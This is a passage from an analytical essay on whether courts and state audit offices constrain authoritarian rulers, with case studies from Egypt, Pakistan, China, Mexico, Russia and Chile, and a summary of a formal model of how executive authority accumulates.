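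The Egyptian court therefore constrained Mubarak on election rules from 1987 until 2001, and the election supervision it ordered in 2000 lasted about seven years. It never constrained him on emergency powers. Its rulings against Nasser's economic policies don't count as constraint because Mubarak wanted those policies gone.

The court became powerful again after Mubarak fell in February 2011 and a council of generals took over. In June 2012, according to JURIST's *Egypt high court dissolves parliament* (2012), it found that a third of the members of the new, freely elected parliament had won their seats illegally, and it dissolved the whole body. The same day, it struck down a law that would have barred senior figures from Mubarak's government from politics. In The National's *Egypt courts the unknown in journey to democracy*, the lawyer Mona Zulfiqar defended the judges as impartial, arguing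 that they had twice ruled against Mubarak's parliaments. But *Sounds of Silence*, a 2018 article, argues that the court's rulings from 2012 to 2014 helped block the transition to democracy and eased the way for the military coup of July 2013.

Zulfiqar was right that the legal reasoning resembled that of the earlier cases. But most of the judges now owed their seats to Mubarak's later appointments. The ruling removed an elected rival to the generals, who then took over the power to legislate, so it did not constrain them, whatever the judges' motives.

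### Pakistan in 2007

General Musharraf, who had ruled Pakistan since a coup in 1999, confronted Chief Justice Chaudhry openly. Under Chaudhry, the Supreme Court had blocked the sale of the state steel company and demanded information about people the security services were suspected of abducting. Musharraf also wanted another term as president while still head of the army, and the judges might have stopped him. In March 2007 he summoned Chaudhry and told him to resign, then suspended him when he refused.

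Lawyers boycotted the courts and marched, and crowds lined the roads when Chaudhry travelled to speak to them. According to research by Shoaib Ghias, described in Moustafa's review, the lawyers took such risks to protect the judges because the courts had protected their associations from government interference. On 20 July the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry, and Musharraf accepted the decision. The ruling constrained Musharraf on a core interest, because Chaudhry would soon preside over the challenge to Musharraf's own candidacy.

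It lasted fifteen weeks. On 3 November, before the court had ruled on his re-election, Musharraf suspended the constitution and required judges to swear a new oath. About sixty senior judges refused or were not invited to take it, and lost their posts. Police arrested thousands of lawyers. A reconstituted Supreme Court then approved his re-election.

The lawyers could not reverse this alone. Musharraf gave up command of the army at the end of November, under domestic and foreign pressure, and his allies lost the parliamentary election of February 2008. When the winning parties prepared to impeach him that August, the army under its new chief did not protect him, and he resigned. Even then Chaudhry did not return, because the new president, Asif Ali Zardari, was wary of him too. In March 2009 the lawyers began a march to the capital, joined by the party of Nawaz Sharif, Zardari's main rival.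 The government agreed to reinstate Chaudhry before they arrived, by most accounts after the army chief had urged it to.

The lawyers kept the dispute going for two years and made it harder to keep Chaudhry out of office. But the outcome also depended on an election that Musharraf lost and on generals who would not use force for him. Chile's judges had likewise relied on commanders who would accept a fair vote. Egypt's human rights groups had skilled lawyers and foreign support, but no mass following and no rival party or general on their side when Mubarak changed the court in 2001.

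### Losing ground by small steps

Judges may also give way when nobody threatens them. In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020) model a politician who always obeys the court and still ends up with full power. They had democracies in mind, chiefly the United States.

In their model, authority over some policy area runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In every period the politician claims an amount and the judges accept or reject it. Whatever they accept stays lawful permanently. If they reject a claim, authority stays permanently at the level they had already accepted. The judges' ideal level is κ + θ, where θ is positive in an emergency and negative in periods when strong government is unusually unwelcome. If authority is at level y, the judges' loss in that period is (y − κ − θ)².

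To illustrate the model, suppose κ is 0.2, the authority already accepted is 0.3, and the judges value each period at nine-tenths of the one before. In an ordinary period, when θ is 0, the politician asks for 0.31. The judges already think 0.3 is too much. Accepting would raise their loss from 0.01 to 0.0121 in every period, a discounted total of 0.021. Rejecting would avoid that increase, but it would also restrict the government in any future war or epidemic.

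Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a catastrophe in the next period raises θ to 10. Full authority during the catastrophe would be worth about 7.5 to the judges, even after subtracting the loss from never getting it back. A 1 in 100 chance of that gain is worth about 0.068 today, three times what they lose by accepting. If the catastrophe were ten times less likely, the politician could ask for 0.303 instead, and the judges would still do better to accept. Even if they plan to refuse the next claim, they will face the same choice when it comes.

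Howell and colleagues prove that in every period, however calm, the judges will accept some small new claim of authority, and that the politician's authority eventually becomes complete. The judges do impose limits along the way, because a politician who asks for too much at once will lose, but an astute politician never asks for too much. The power to halt all expansion for good weakens the judges, because it is too drastic for them to want to use.

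The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the worst possible emergency is enormous. With the figures above, θ must be able to exceed 10, ten times the entire range of authority, however rarely it does so. With milder emergencies, authority still grows but may stop short of 1. The second is that judges can never take back authority they have granted. A court that could lend power for the length of a war would not have to choose between permanent refusal and permanent consent. The Roman Republic granted power temporarily, with dictators holding office for about six months. Howell and colleagues point out that this worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar abused it.

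If the model is changed so that a rejection blocks only claims as large as the one rejected, the judges still accept small steps, but the proof that authority becomes complete no longer covers every case. Elections help restrain only a politician who is quite likely to lose, and so fears leaving the new powers to an opponent. The journal version, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), describes the accumulation of authority as "often persistent", which is more cautious than the 2020 paper's statement that the executive inevitably prevails.

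The Egyptian record fits the model only in part. Emergency powers did become permanent with the judges' consent, but Moustafa argues that they consented because resistance seemed futile, whereas the judges in the model have nothing to fear. The judges took authority over election rules away from the government for more than a decade, and Mubarak got it back by choosing new judges. In the model, judges who are friendlier to the politician have a higher κ and let authority grow in larger steps.

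## What does a ruler gain when citizens can sue officials?

The judges who troubled Mubarak ruled on laws and elections, but most suits against a government concern smaller things, such as a fine, a demolished house or a licence that was never issued. Rulers who would never let a court decide who succeeds them have often welcomed these suits as a source of information about their officials.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

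A ruler must depend on governors, police chiefs and tax collectors to run the country. They know far more than he does about their districts and have little reason to report anything that might get them dismissed. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person relies on another whose interests differ from his own and whom he cannot easily watch. Suppose the central government caps levies on farmers. A county chief collects twice the permitted amount, keeps some of it and reports that he has obeyed. The provincial governor passes the report on to the capital because he would look bad if his counties misbehaved.

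McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of supervising officials. In a "police patrol", overseers look for misconduct by inspecting a sample of what officials do. In a "fire alarm" system, overseers make it easy for people whom officials have harmed to complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the United States Congress, which critics accused of neglecting its duty to supervise government agencies, had sensibly preferred fire alarms, because the people who complain do most of the work of finding misconduct.

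Citizens' complaints can reveal more unlawful decisions to a ruler than random inspections do. Suppose officials make 100,000 decisions a year and 500 are unlawful. Inspectors who read 1,000 files at random would find about five of the unlawful ones, but if one victim in five complained, the ruler would hear of 100. When citizens sue, they identify the abuse, collect the documents and pay the fee, and judges then filter out unfounded claims and record the results.

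Citizen lawsuits alert a ruler to misconduct only if someone has both a grievance and the courage to sue. An official who steals from the treasury harms no one in particular, so there is no obvious plaintiff. Victims also keep quiet if the official can punish them or controls the judge.

Several dictatorships have turned to citizens' lawsuits to expose official misconduct after other methods fell short. Moustafa reports that Indonesia under President Suharto set up administrative courts after decades of failed campaigns against corruption in the bureaucracy, and that communist Poland created an administrative court in 1980.

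### China's Administrative Litigation Law

China's National People's Congress passed the Administrative Litigation Law in April 1989, and it took effect in October 1990. According to Ginsburg and Moustafa, the Communist Party turned to administrative law as ideology lost influence and the usual chain of command became less effective. China Daily's English text of the law, titled *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), lets any citizen, company or other organisation sue an agency that has infringed their lawful rights through a "specific administrative act", such as a detention, fine, seizure or refused licence. The agency has to prove that it acted lawfully, and a judge who finds that it did not can annul the act.

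Article 12 of the 1989 law barred lawsuits over four subjects: acts of state in fields such as defence and diplomacy, regulations and orders that apply generally, agencies' decisions about their own staff, and matters on which a statute gives an agency the final decision. A farmer could sue the township that had fined him but could not sue over the regulation on which the fine was based. He also could not sue a party committee, because the party is not an administrative agency, although its committees direct the governments he could sue.

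Plaintiffs did better than one might expect. The legal scholar Randall Peerenboom, cited by Moustafa, found around the turn of the century that they won 40 per cent of their cases in whole or in part. That figure probably includes many cases in which the agency backed down before judgment. Court statistics from the late 1990s show that plaintiffs withdrew about half of all suits. Some withdrew because an official had quietly cancelled the fine and others because an official had threatened them, but the statistics do not separate the two.

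The legislature's Standing Committee revised the law in November 2014, effective May 2015. The first article of the old law listed "safeguarding and supervising" officials' use of their powers as an aim, while the new one, in LexisNexis' *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2014), lists only supervising it. The revision also removed the word "specific" from the right to sue. Courts now had to register any complaint that met the formal conditions, plaintiffs had six months to sue instead of three, and the head of the agency was expected to appear in court. Judges could fine the head personally for ignoring a judgment.

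Plaintiffs could now also ask a judge to examine the official document on which a decision rested, but not if it was a regulation of a ministry, a provincial government or the State Council, China's cabinet. A judge who finds a lesser document unlawful can only decline to apply it and advise the issuing body to change it. Chinese courts heard 2.421 million first-instance administrative cases between 2016 and September 2024, and reviewed a document in only 2,664 of them, or about one in 900. These figures come from Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Zhang Jun delivering the specialized report* (2025), which summarises a report to the Standing Committee by Zhang Jun, the court's president.

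Zhang also complained that some agencies did not carry out judgments fully or on time, and proposed that courts tell the local party committee which cases agencies had lost and whether they had complied. In April 2024, the party group that leads his court had sent the party's central leadership its first special written report on administrative trials. Zhang told legislators that supervising agencies meant supporting them.

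One of Zhang's examples shows what a persistent plaintiff can achieve without winning. Three brothers named Sun had filed 137 suits and retrial applications about social insurance. The trial court dismissed the suits as filed too late. The Supreme People's Court found nothing wrong with that ruling, but it thought the brothers' demands were basically reasonable and brought in the agencies to negotiate a settlement. In the same report, Zhang said his court was considering how to curb abusive administrative litigation, a label that could easily cover people like the Suns.

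In 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Administrative case appeal rate and application for retrial rate decrease year-on-year* (2026), courts accepted more than 330,000 first-instance administrative cases, 13.9 per cent more than the year before. Agencies lost 25,099 cases by judgment, about 8 per cent of the number accepted. This is not a win rate, because many cases end without a judgment and the published figures do not include the number that reached one. Citizens brought 1.115 million complaints, over three times the number of court cases, through administrative reconsideration, in which a government office instead of a court reviews officials' decisions. The reviewers corrected 72,000 unlawful or improper acts.

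China's courts handled 37.486 million cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). New suits against officials therefore made up a little under 1 per cent of the total.

### Taking local courts away from local governments

Lawsuits are of little use in alerting a ruler to misconduct if the officials being sued can control the courts. Until 2014, Chinese county and city governments approved the budgets of their local courts, including judges' pay, and had the final say on promotions. In a Supreme People's Court survey of local judges just before the reform, 68 per cent named local protectionism as the major reason for biased rulings.

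The party leadership then began to move control over local courts' money and personnel up to the provinces. The reform started with 152 courts in 2014 and had reached more than 70 per cent of some 3,500 by the end of 2021. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, used this gradual rollout as an experiment. They compared the change in rulings at courts that had switched with the change over the same period at courts still waiting, a method known as difference-in-differences. From 133 million published judgments, they picked out more than six million suits between firms. The loser normally pays the court fees, so they used the judge's division of the fees to measure how far each side had won.

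By that measure, local firms sued by outsiders won about 45 per cent of the time. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Judicial Centralization in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that the reform cut this rate by 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3 per cent of its original level. The rate fell by 15.8 per cent for firms with ties to the local government. Part of the change came from the judges themselves, because in cases filed before the reform, the same judge favoured local firms less when deciding after it. The effect on judges is probably larger than the average fall, because small outside firms with poorer chances of winning became more willing to sue big local ones.

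Firms with ties to provincial or central government kept their advantage. The local side's win rate fell by 5.3 percentage points when both firms came from the same province, but by only 1.8 when the plaintiff came from another one. The reform freed judges from the mayor but left them dependent on the provincial government above him, which now paid them. That government had no reason to favour one of its counties over another, but it still had reasons to favour its own firms over those from outside.

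The research design is strong, since nothing that Liu and colleagues measured about a place predicted when the reform would reach it. But the study covers disputes between firms, not suits against officials. Hu, Peng and Su (2024) come closer in *Empowering through Courts*. They found that the same reform reduced judges' bias towards local governments, whose opponents in court were mostly contractors and suppliers, and made it harder for those governments to borrow.

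Liu and colleagues could do this work because the courts had put their judgments online. They report that readers used the published judgments in campaigns on issues the central government considered sensitive, and that a database for court staff replaced the public one in 2024. The leadership can still use the judgments to learn what local officials are doing, but the public and outside researchers have lost access to them.

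### Amparo suits and hand-picked judges

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party had an older version of the same arrangement. Anyone who believed that an official had violated his constitutional rights could ask a federal judge for an *amparo*, or protection. A successful suit protected only the person who brought it. An unconstitutional statute stayed in force for everyone else, and each person it harmed had to sue separately. Citizens could therefore challenge how a bureaucrat had applied a policy without endangering the policy itself.

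The party had little to fear from the judges. Every president of the period appointed at least 30 per cent of the Supreme Court, and most appointed over half. Nearly half of the justices served for less than six years. Yet *Informing the Autocrat* (Dauzat 2020) presents evidence that these loyalists repeatedly ruled against the state.

| Study that Dauzat cites | Cases | Share the government lost |
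|---|---|---|
| González Casanova | 3,700 Supreme Court amparo decisions against the executive | 34% |
| Schwarz | Administrative and labour cases in federal courts | 61% |
| Schwarz | All federal cases with the government as a party, 1964–68 | 43% |
| Herrera-Martin | 510 Supreme Court rulings on expropriation orders | 52% |

In Dauzat's account, a dictator lets officials profit from their posts because it keeps them loyal, but if they extort too much, investors leave. He therefore wants them to steal, but only up to a point. He cannot see how much they take, but he can find out from lawsuits if he trusts the judges.

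On this argument, the judges must not be too independent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that officials' demands on firms are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that the ruler tolerates anything up to 40. A judge who shares his view rules against every official who demands more than 40, so the ruler can enforce each verdict without checking the case. A stricter judge, who tolerates only 10, rules against every official who demands between 10 and 100. A third of these verdicts, those between 10 and 40, punish conduct that the ruler allows, so he has to check each case himself, which is the work the court was meant to save him. If the judge tolerates 35, however, the ruler may accept the few rulings he dislikes in order to reassure investors.

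Dauzat tested the theory on many dictatorships. The test used swings in world prices for their exports, which rulers do not control, as shocks to their need for investment. The results were largely consistent with the theory, though they are weaker evidence of what any particular ruler learned from his courts.

Some of these rulings may have hurt the rulers themselves. Argentina's military junta had appointed every member of the Supreme Court, but in 1980 the court made the government compensate sugar mill owners for a fall in the currency. The lower court had awarded over 23 billion pesos, perhaps $13 million at the exchange rates of the time. Dauzat found no sign that the junta refused to pay or punished the judges.

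The Mexican expropriation cases are harder to judge. State and municipal governments issued almost two-thirds of the orders and the federal government the rest, but Dauzat reports outcomes by legal ground, not by level of government. About half of the rulings were on procedural grounds, and an official can usually correct a procedural fault by restarting the expropriation. In 114 cases, the dispute was whether the expropriation served a public purpose, and the owners won 68 per cent of them. If the president issued some of the orders that owners defeated on this ground, and he gave up the land for good, the court constrained him in a small way.

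Neither ruler gave up anything he needed to stay in power. A court that hears suits against officials can constrain them tightly without constraining the ruler, because he chooses the judges, decides which subjects they may not rule on, and can usually change the rules they apply.

### Rightful resistance

The political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li drew a more hopeful lesson from rural China, where villagers in the 1990s used the central government's own documents against local officials. Villagers quoted the national limit on rural levies, 5 per cent of average income, to township leaders who charged more, and the village election law to officials who rigged the vote. O'Brien and Li called this "rightful resistance", in which people hold the powerful to their own words, stay close to what the law allows, and look for allies elsewhere in the state. People who resist this way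 can claim to be loyal, which makes them harder to punish, and they may come to think of themselves as citizens with rights.

Villagers who did this were still mostly helping the centre to control the townships. It is less clear whether the same tactic works against the centre. The best Chinese example of such an attempt followed the death of Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer, in March 2003. Police in Guangzhou had detained him under State Council rules on migrants without papers, and he was beaten to death in custody. Three legal scholars petitioned the Standing Committee to review the rules, arguing that China's own legislation allowed people to be deprived of their liberty only under a statute. The State Council abolished the rules that June.

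The scholars had used the government's own law against it, and the government backed down. But it did so before the Standing Committee had ruled, leaving it unsettled whether the State Council could lose such a case. The leaders had also taken office only months earlier and may have been glad to drop an embarrassing policy they had inherited. One of the three petitioners, Xu Zhiyong, later demanded that officials disclose their wealth and that Xi Jinping resign. In 2023 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for subversion.

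Egyptian litigants with a similar argument could go to judges who had the power to annul statutes and who, for some years, used that power against Mubarak's election laws. Chinese judges cannot annul even a ministry's regulation. A citizen who believes the State Council has broken the law can only write to the Standing Committee, whose members answer to the same party leadership.

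## Can a state auditor report on the rulers who appoint it?

Theft from the treasury rarely leads to a lawsuit, so someone has to check the government's accounts to find it. In most countries, the state's highest audit office, formally called a supreme audit institution, does this.

Auditors work in much the same order everywhere. They draw up a yearly plan, picking ministries, provinces or state companies that spend a lot or have caused trouble before. They compare the accounts with contracts, invoices and bank records, and may visit the projects the money was meant to fund. They send a draft to the body they have examined, which can dispute it, and then deliver a final report. They pass suspected crimes to prosecutors, and later check whether the body has corrected its mistakes. This follow-up is often weak. In a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices by the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which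 supports such offices around the world, only 40 per cent regularly involved the government in following up their audits, and parliaments took part about as rarely.

An auditor may hold three powers: to look at the accounts, to publish the findings, and to block a payment or decree before it takes effect. Looking at the accounts is enough for a ruler who only wants to monitor his subordinates. But when the president in the earlier example gives a port to his son-in-law, an auditor who can only look tells him what he already knows. If she can publish, the port's owners, the generals and the foreign lenders learn of the gift on the same day, and each knows that the others know. If she can block, the decree has no force until the president overrules or replaces her.

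### What independence would require

Members of the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the world association of state audit offices, adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977. According to its main passage, reproduced in INTOSAI's *Independence*, auditors need independence from the bodies they audit and protection against outside influence. States should establish the audit office in the constitution, and a supreme court should protect it from interference. The drafters conceded that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state. As the INTOSAI Development Initiative explains the declaration, an independent office chooses its own audits, writes its own reports, asks parliament directly for money and decides how to spend it.

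The Mexico Declaration of 2007 expanded this into eight principles, which PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, from the association of Pacific audit offices, lists:

- an effective legal framework
- independence for the head of the office
- a broad mandate, with full discretion in carrying it out
- unrestricted access to information
- the right and duty to report
- freedom over the content, timing and publication of reports
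- effective ways of following up recommendations
- control over the office's own money, management and staff

None of the eight principles in INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* ("SAI" is short for supreme audit institution) gives an auditor the power to block anything, so an office could satisfy all eight and still be unable to stop an unlawful payment. The Lima Declaration discusses audits carried out before the state spends money, but warns that they create a great deal of work and blur responsibility. The Mexico Declaration states that no office met all of its detailed provisions at the time.

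Independence has since declined. IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2020* recorded slight falls since 2017 on seven of the eight principles of auditor independence, most often in less democratic and middle-income countries. Offices scored lowest on control over their own money and administration. In a 2026 report, the OECD noted that the 2023 survey had found a third consecutive decline, and that many laws guarantee independence that offices lack in practice. The share of offices with full access to information had also fallen far below its 2017 level of 70 per cent.

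These figures allow only a rough comparison of regimes, and they rest mainly on what audit offices report about themselves. An auditor who owes his job to a dictator has reasons to call himself independent. In the 2020 report, the Asian group of audit offices, which includes both Japan's and China's, scored above the world average.

### China's audit storms

China's 1982 constitution created a national audit body, and the National Audit Office opened in 1983. The premier, who heads the government, directs its audits, and the constitution bars other administrative bodies, organisations and individuals from interfering in them. Local audit offices answer both to the government at their own level and to the audit office above. By the standard of the Lima Declaration, the National Audit Office is fairly independent of the ministries it audits but not of the premier.

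The South China Morning Post reported that China's National Audit Office was obscure until Premier Zhu Rongji picked Li Jinhua to lead it in March 1998. In June 2003, the office posted its annual report to the legislature's Standing Committee on its website for the first time. The report named ministries that had misused money, and newspapers called it an "audit storm".

A bigger controversy followed a year later. *Audit* (Li 2004), an article by the reporter Li Jing, describes how the auditor-general told legislators that 41 of the 55 central departments his office had examined had misused 1.4 billion yuan, about $170 million, from the 2003 budget. Most of it had gone to staff or office buildings. His chief example was the sports administration, which since 1999 had misused 131 million yuan belonging to China's Olympic committee. The authorities punished nearly 600 people, and viewers of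 state television voted the auditor-general their economic figure of the year.

The 2005 report criticised 38 government bodies, including the health and education ministries. *Many ministries misused funds, report says* (Su, 2005) found that only eight departments had sent the auditors a plan for correcting the problems by early October. The following March, the audit office announced that it had recovered 5.44 billion of the 9.1 billion yuan misused, about 60 per cent, according to Shanghai Daily's *China recovers billions in misused state funds* (2006). This figure came from the office itself, and nobody outside could check it.

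Li did not publish everything he found. In June 2006 he told legislators that 48 central departments and 274 units attached to them had misused 5.51 billion yuan, but he named none of them. In September his office posted a list of offenders online, and China Daily's *State fund violations listed by NAO* (2006) reported that the list apparently contained fewer than 48 departments.

Li thought that taxpayers deserved an account of how the state spent their money, and he told Wu (2008), in *Auditor who whipped up storms says weather improving*, that publicity was the best cure for corruption. But the reports were also useful to Zhu's successor, Wen Jiabao. He had been premier for little more than a year when the 2004 storm began, and China Daily (2004) reported that it had caught his attention. Ministers had to explain themselves to him as well as to the newspapers. Nothing in these reports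 went against Wen or the party's top leadership, and a premier who disliked a finding could have kept it off the website. The audits monitored ministers for the leadership, although they told the public far more than such monitoring usually does.

The office also audits individual officials, typically when they leave a post. In its 2005 report, auditors accused the former heads of ten state companies of using 1.6 billion yuan unlawfully (China Daily 2005). The party department that manages officials' careers usually requests these audits and can consult the results when deciding on promotions. An audit at departure may come after the money is gone and the official has a better job, so later rules encouraged auditors to examine officials still in office.

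In March 2018 the Chinese Communist Party put a new Central Audit Commission above the National Audit Office. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs the commission. His original deputies were the premier, Li Keqiang, and Zhao Leji, who then ran the party's discipline inspectors. The commission's staff work inside the audit office, under the auditor-general. The change shifted some control over the auditors from the premier to Xi. Under this arrangement, no auditor can open an inquiry into Xi without his consent.

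The office still publishes its findings on subordinates. According to Asia News Network's *China’s sweeping audit uncovers misuse of funds, tightens oversight*, the 2025 report covered more than 430 serious cases, involving over 1,400 people and 63 billion yuan, that auditors had passed to other authorities since May 2024. Auditors can order a body to correct its accounts, but they depend on prosecutors and party inspectors to punish anyone for a serious offence.

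### Do audits reduce theft?

The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment on audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with state money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 per cent of such projects. Before building began, officials told a randomly chosen group of the villages that auditors would certainly come. After the roads were finished, engineers dug into them to estimate how much stone, sand and labour the villages had actually paid for, and compared this with the accounts.

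Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reported that the certainty of an audit cut missing spending by eight percentage points. In villages without that certainty, a little over a quarter of the money disappeared. Most of the theft therefore continued even when everyone knew the auditors were coming, perhaps because an audit often uncovers bad paperwork without proving a crime. Village leaders who expected an audit also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which was harder for an auditor to object to.

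Brazil's federal government ran a larger programme, using lotteries to choose the towns whose spending of federal money it would audit. Some towns were chosen more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. They found that an earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action against a town's officials about 20 per cent more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal punishment rather than fear of the voters. If they are right, a dictatorship with obedient prosecutors could get much the same benefit without elections.

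The Chinese evidence is weaker. In a 2012 study of Chinese provinces from 1999 to 2008, Jin Liu and Bin Lin found that auditors uncovered more irregularities where corruption was worse, and that corruption was lower where officials did more to correct the irregularities auditors had found. But a well-run province may be both less corrupt and quicker to correct irregularities, whatever the auditors do.

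In all three studies, auditors examined people below the government that ran the programme or set its rules. The Indonesian audit agency reported to the president, and Olken's experiment measured how well it monitored village heads for him. An experiment on audits of the president himself would need his permission.

### Russia's Accounts Chamber

Russia's Accounts Chamber can investigate and publish, and it still finds serious problems. In July 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, described the Chamber's audit of three bodies under the construction ministry. One of them, RosKapStroy, signed 39 state and municipal contracts worth 105 billion roubles between 2022 and 2025 and completed only one. The state awarded 38 of the 39 without competition, and RosKapStroy passed more than half to subcontractors. Another body had built up 11.9 billion roubles in its accounts, and the auditors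 proposed that the government take back half.

The Chamber's reports on the government as a whole are less critical. It approved the government's account of the 2025 budget while counting 580 billion roubles of violations and shortcomings, a little over 1 per cent of the nearly 43 trillion roubles spent, according to Klerk, a Russian accounting website. It praised a more than twentyfold fall in bookkeeping violations. In March 2026 its chairman, Boris Kovalchuk, put the "economic effect" of its work in 2025 at 653 billion roubles, 4.4 times the previous year's figure, according to TASS's *Economic effect from Accounts Chamber activities reach $8.3 bln in 2025*. Part of that increase may come from a new way of counting.

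President Vladimir Putin nominated Kovalchuk, the son of a banker close to him, to head the Accounts Chamber in 2024. Much of the federal budget is secret, including most military spending, so outsiders cannot tell what the Chamber finds there or whether anybody acts on it. In its published reports, the Chamber criticises agencies and makes suggestions to the government. This is useful to a ruler who wants to know why contractors have finished one project out of 39.

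### Chile's comptroller and the 1978 referendum

The staff of Chile's comptroller general reviewed the legality of the president's decrees before publication, and a decree that failed this review did not take effect. The president could override an objection only with the signatures of all his ministers. From 1970 to 1973 the office repeatedly forced Allende to collect these signatures when he took over private companies, and his opponents praised it as a defender of the law.

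After the coup, the junta expanded the auditors' powers. In October 1973 it gave them access to all administrative information, let them examine state companies and allowed them to discipline officials who withheld documents. Jiménez (2021), drawing partly on interviews with former staff, explains in *La posición de la Contraloría General de la República* that the officers hoped to uncover crimes in the companies Allende had nationalised. The officers were disappointed when the auditors found waste but not the expected crimes.

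The office first lost its power to block decrees. From September to December 1973 the junta sent it decrees only to be recorded. In November 1974 the comptroller, Héctor Humeres, used his right to exempt "non-essential" matters from review to exempt arrests, expulsions and confiscations made on security grounds. Two years earlier, his lawyers had been blocking the takeover of factories. A church-backed human rights group asked him to reverse the exemption, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights complained that his office had become little more than a notary. Pinochet also wanted to receive the office's objections privately that year, but Humeres refused.

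By 1977 the office was becoming less compliant. It investigated Santiago's provincial treasurer over tax deals with wealthy people that had cost the state about $7 million, and the treasurer spent three months in prison. That July, Humeres made expulsions and detentions under emergency powers subject to review again. Newspapers that supported the regime attacked him, and the editor of one called the office a giant octopus. The junta had already abolished a rule that guaranteed the office at least 0.39 per cent of planned state spending, and the government cut the office's 1978 budget by 17 per cent.

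On 21 December 1977, Pinochet announced a referendum asking Chileans to back him against a United Nations resolution condemning his regime for human rights abuses. His government sent the decree to the comptroller, Humeres, on 27 December, and he returned it the next day. He objected that the constitution allowed referendums only in certain cases, that the president could not put his government's legitimacy to a vote without the junta's approval, that the decree unlawfully made voting compulsory, and that nobody had authorised the spending. Pinochet would need a law, which required the consent of every commander in the junta, and two of them opposed the referendum.

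By returning the decree, Humeres was challenging the president's right to act alone. Pinochet's supporters pointed out that such returns were routine, and the office had returned almost 9 per cent of the 163,277 acts it received that year. Robert Barros argued that the office protected the junta's powers from Pinochet in this way. Because the comptroller insisted that a decree could not change a law, Pinochet had to go back to the other commanders to change one.

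On 29 December the press reported that Pinochet's labour minister, Sergio Fernández, was the new comptroller. He quickly approved a revised decree, and the referendum took place on 4 January. In its *Observaciones del Gobierno de Chile al informe del Grupo de Trabajo Ad-Hoc* (1978), sent to the United Nations that February, the Chilean government denied that Pinochet had removed Humeres and said it had accepted his objections. Humeres had announced his retirement on 5 December, more than three weeks before he rejected the decree.

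The government's date for the announcement is right, so the common story that Pinochet dismissed Humeres for his refusal is too simple. But the rest of its account is hard to believe. Humeres had told his senior staff that he was leaving because of the budget cut, and told a newspaper that he was neither tired nor unfit to work. Pinochet's advisers rushed his retirement through so that a friendlier man could decide. *El Mercurio*, which supported the regime, reported that the "corrected" decree was the same as the original.

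The referendum shows a weakness in Barros's argument. He is right that the office returned thousands of decrees a year and that Pinochet never used his power to override it, so it may well have kept ministries within the junta's laws on ordinary business. But Pinochet did not need to override a comptroller he could replace, and Jiménez finds that the office avoided public conflict for the rest of the dictatorship. Fernández stayed only four months, and in that time he exempted detentions and expulsions again. His successor, Osvaldo Iturriaga, a reserved career official, kept the post for 19 years.

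Meanwhile, the lawyers drafting Chile's new constitution were debating the office's future. One of them, Raúl Bertelsen, wanted it to supervise rather than control. It would still watch the administration and report faults, but it would lose its power to block the administration's actions, and other institutions would have the last word. The 1980 constitution kept the legal review of decrees and gave the office its own chapter, but by then a loyal comptroller was in charge.

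### Hisham Geneina in Egypt

Egypt's Central Auditing Organization, also called the Accountability State Authority, could examine state bodies but could not stop their payments. By 2016 its head, Hisham Geneina, was the last senior official left from the government of Mohamed Morsi, the elected president whom Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, then defence minister, had overthrown in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported Geneina's complaint that prosecutors had not investigated many of his hundreds of reports, including reports on the interior ministry, which runs the police. For most of his time in office, Egypt also had no lower house of parliament to receive his findings, because the constitutional court had dissolved it in 2012.

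In December 2015 the newspaper *Youm7* quoted Geneina as saying that corruption had cost Egypt more than 600 billion pounds, about $68 billion, that year. His office quickly corrected this. *The Limits of Fighting Corruption in Egypt* (Abdel Salam, 2016) explains that the figure covered 2012 to 2015, so the error made the annual cost look four times as high. Sisi appointed a commission, which soon concluded that Geneina had misled the public. Geneina replied that the estimate came from an exhaustive study.

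Egypt's constitution and laws had protected the chief auditor from dismissal. On 9 July 2015, months before the interview, Sisi issued a decree that let him remove the heads of oversight bodies whose actions endangered the state's security, according to Al-Monitor (2016). The decree took effect before the new parliament existed, according to Daily News Egypt's *Court adjourns Hisham Geneina’s lawsuit to 5 September* (2016). Sisi used it to dismiss Geneina on 28 March 2016, hours after a statement by the State Security Prosecution, as DW's *Egypt sacks top auditor after corruption claims* (2016) reported. Geneina's deputy, Hesham Badawi, took over the office, according to a second Al-Monitor article.

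Geneina sued, arguing that his dismissal was unconstitutional, while prosecutors put him on trial for spreading false news. Abdel Salam saw the trial as a way to deter others from sharing information about corruption inside the state. In 2018 a military court sentenced Geneina to five years in prison over a separate statement about documents he said a former army chief was keeping.

Sisi kept the audit office open and let its inspectors into the ministries, and Pinochet also kept his auditors at work. Chile's junta took away the auditors' power to block decrees within weeks of the coup, while expanding their power to inspect. Egypt's auditor could not block anything, so Sisi punished him for publishing instead. China's and Russia's rulers have let their auditors publish as long as the reports concern subordinates, and those auditors have no power to block decrees either.

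In both Chile and Egypt, the rulers also weakened the office before the clash that ended the auditor's career. The junta removed the comptroller's budget guarantee more than two years before the referendum, and five months before the interview, Sisi gave himself the right to dismiss Geneina. The Mexico Declaration's principles on the head's independence and the office's funding would have forbidden both steps, but nobody in either country could enforce them against the ruler.

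## Why did Soviet control agencies fail to restrain Soviet leaders?

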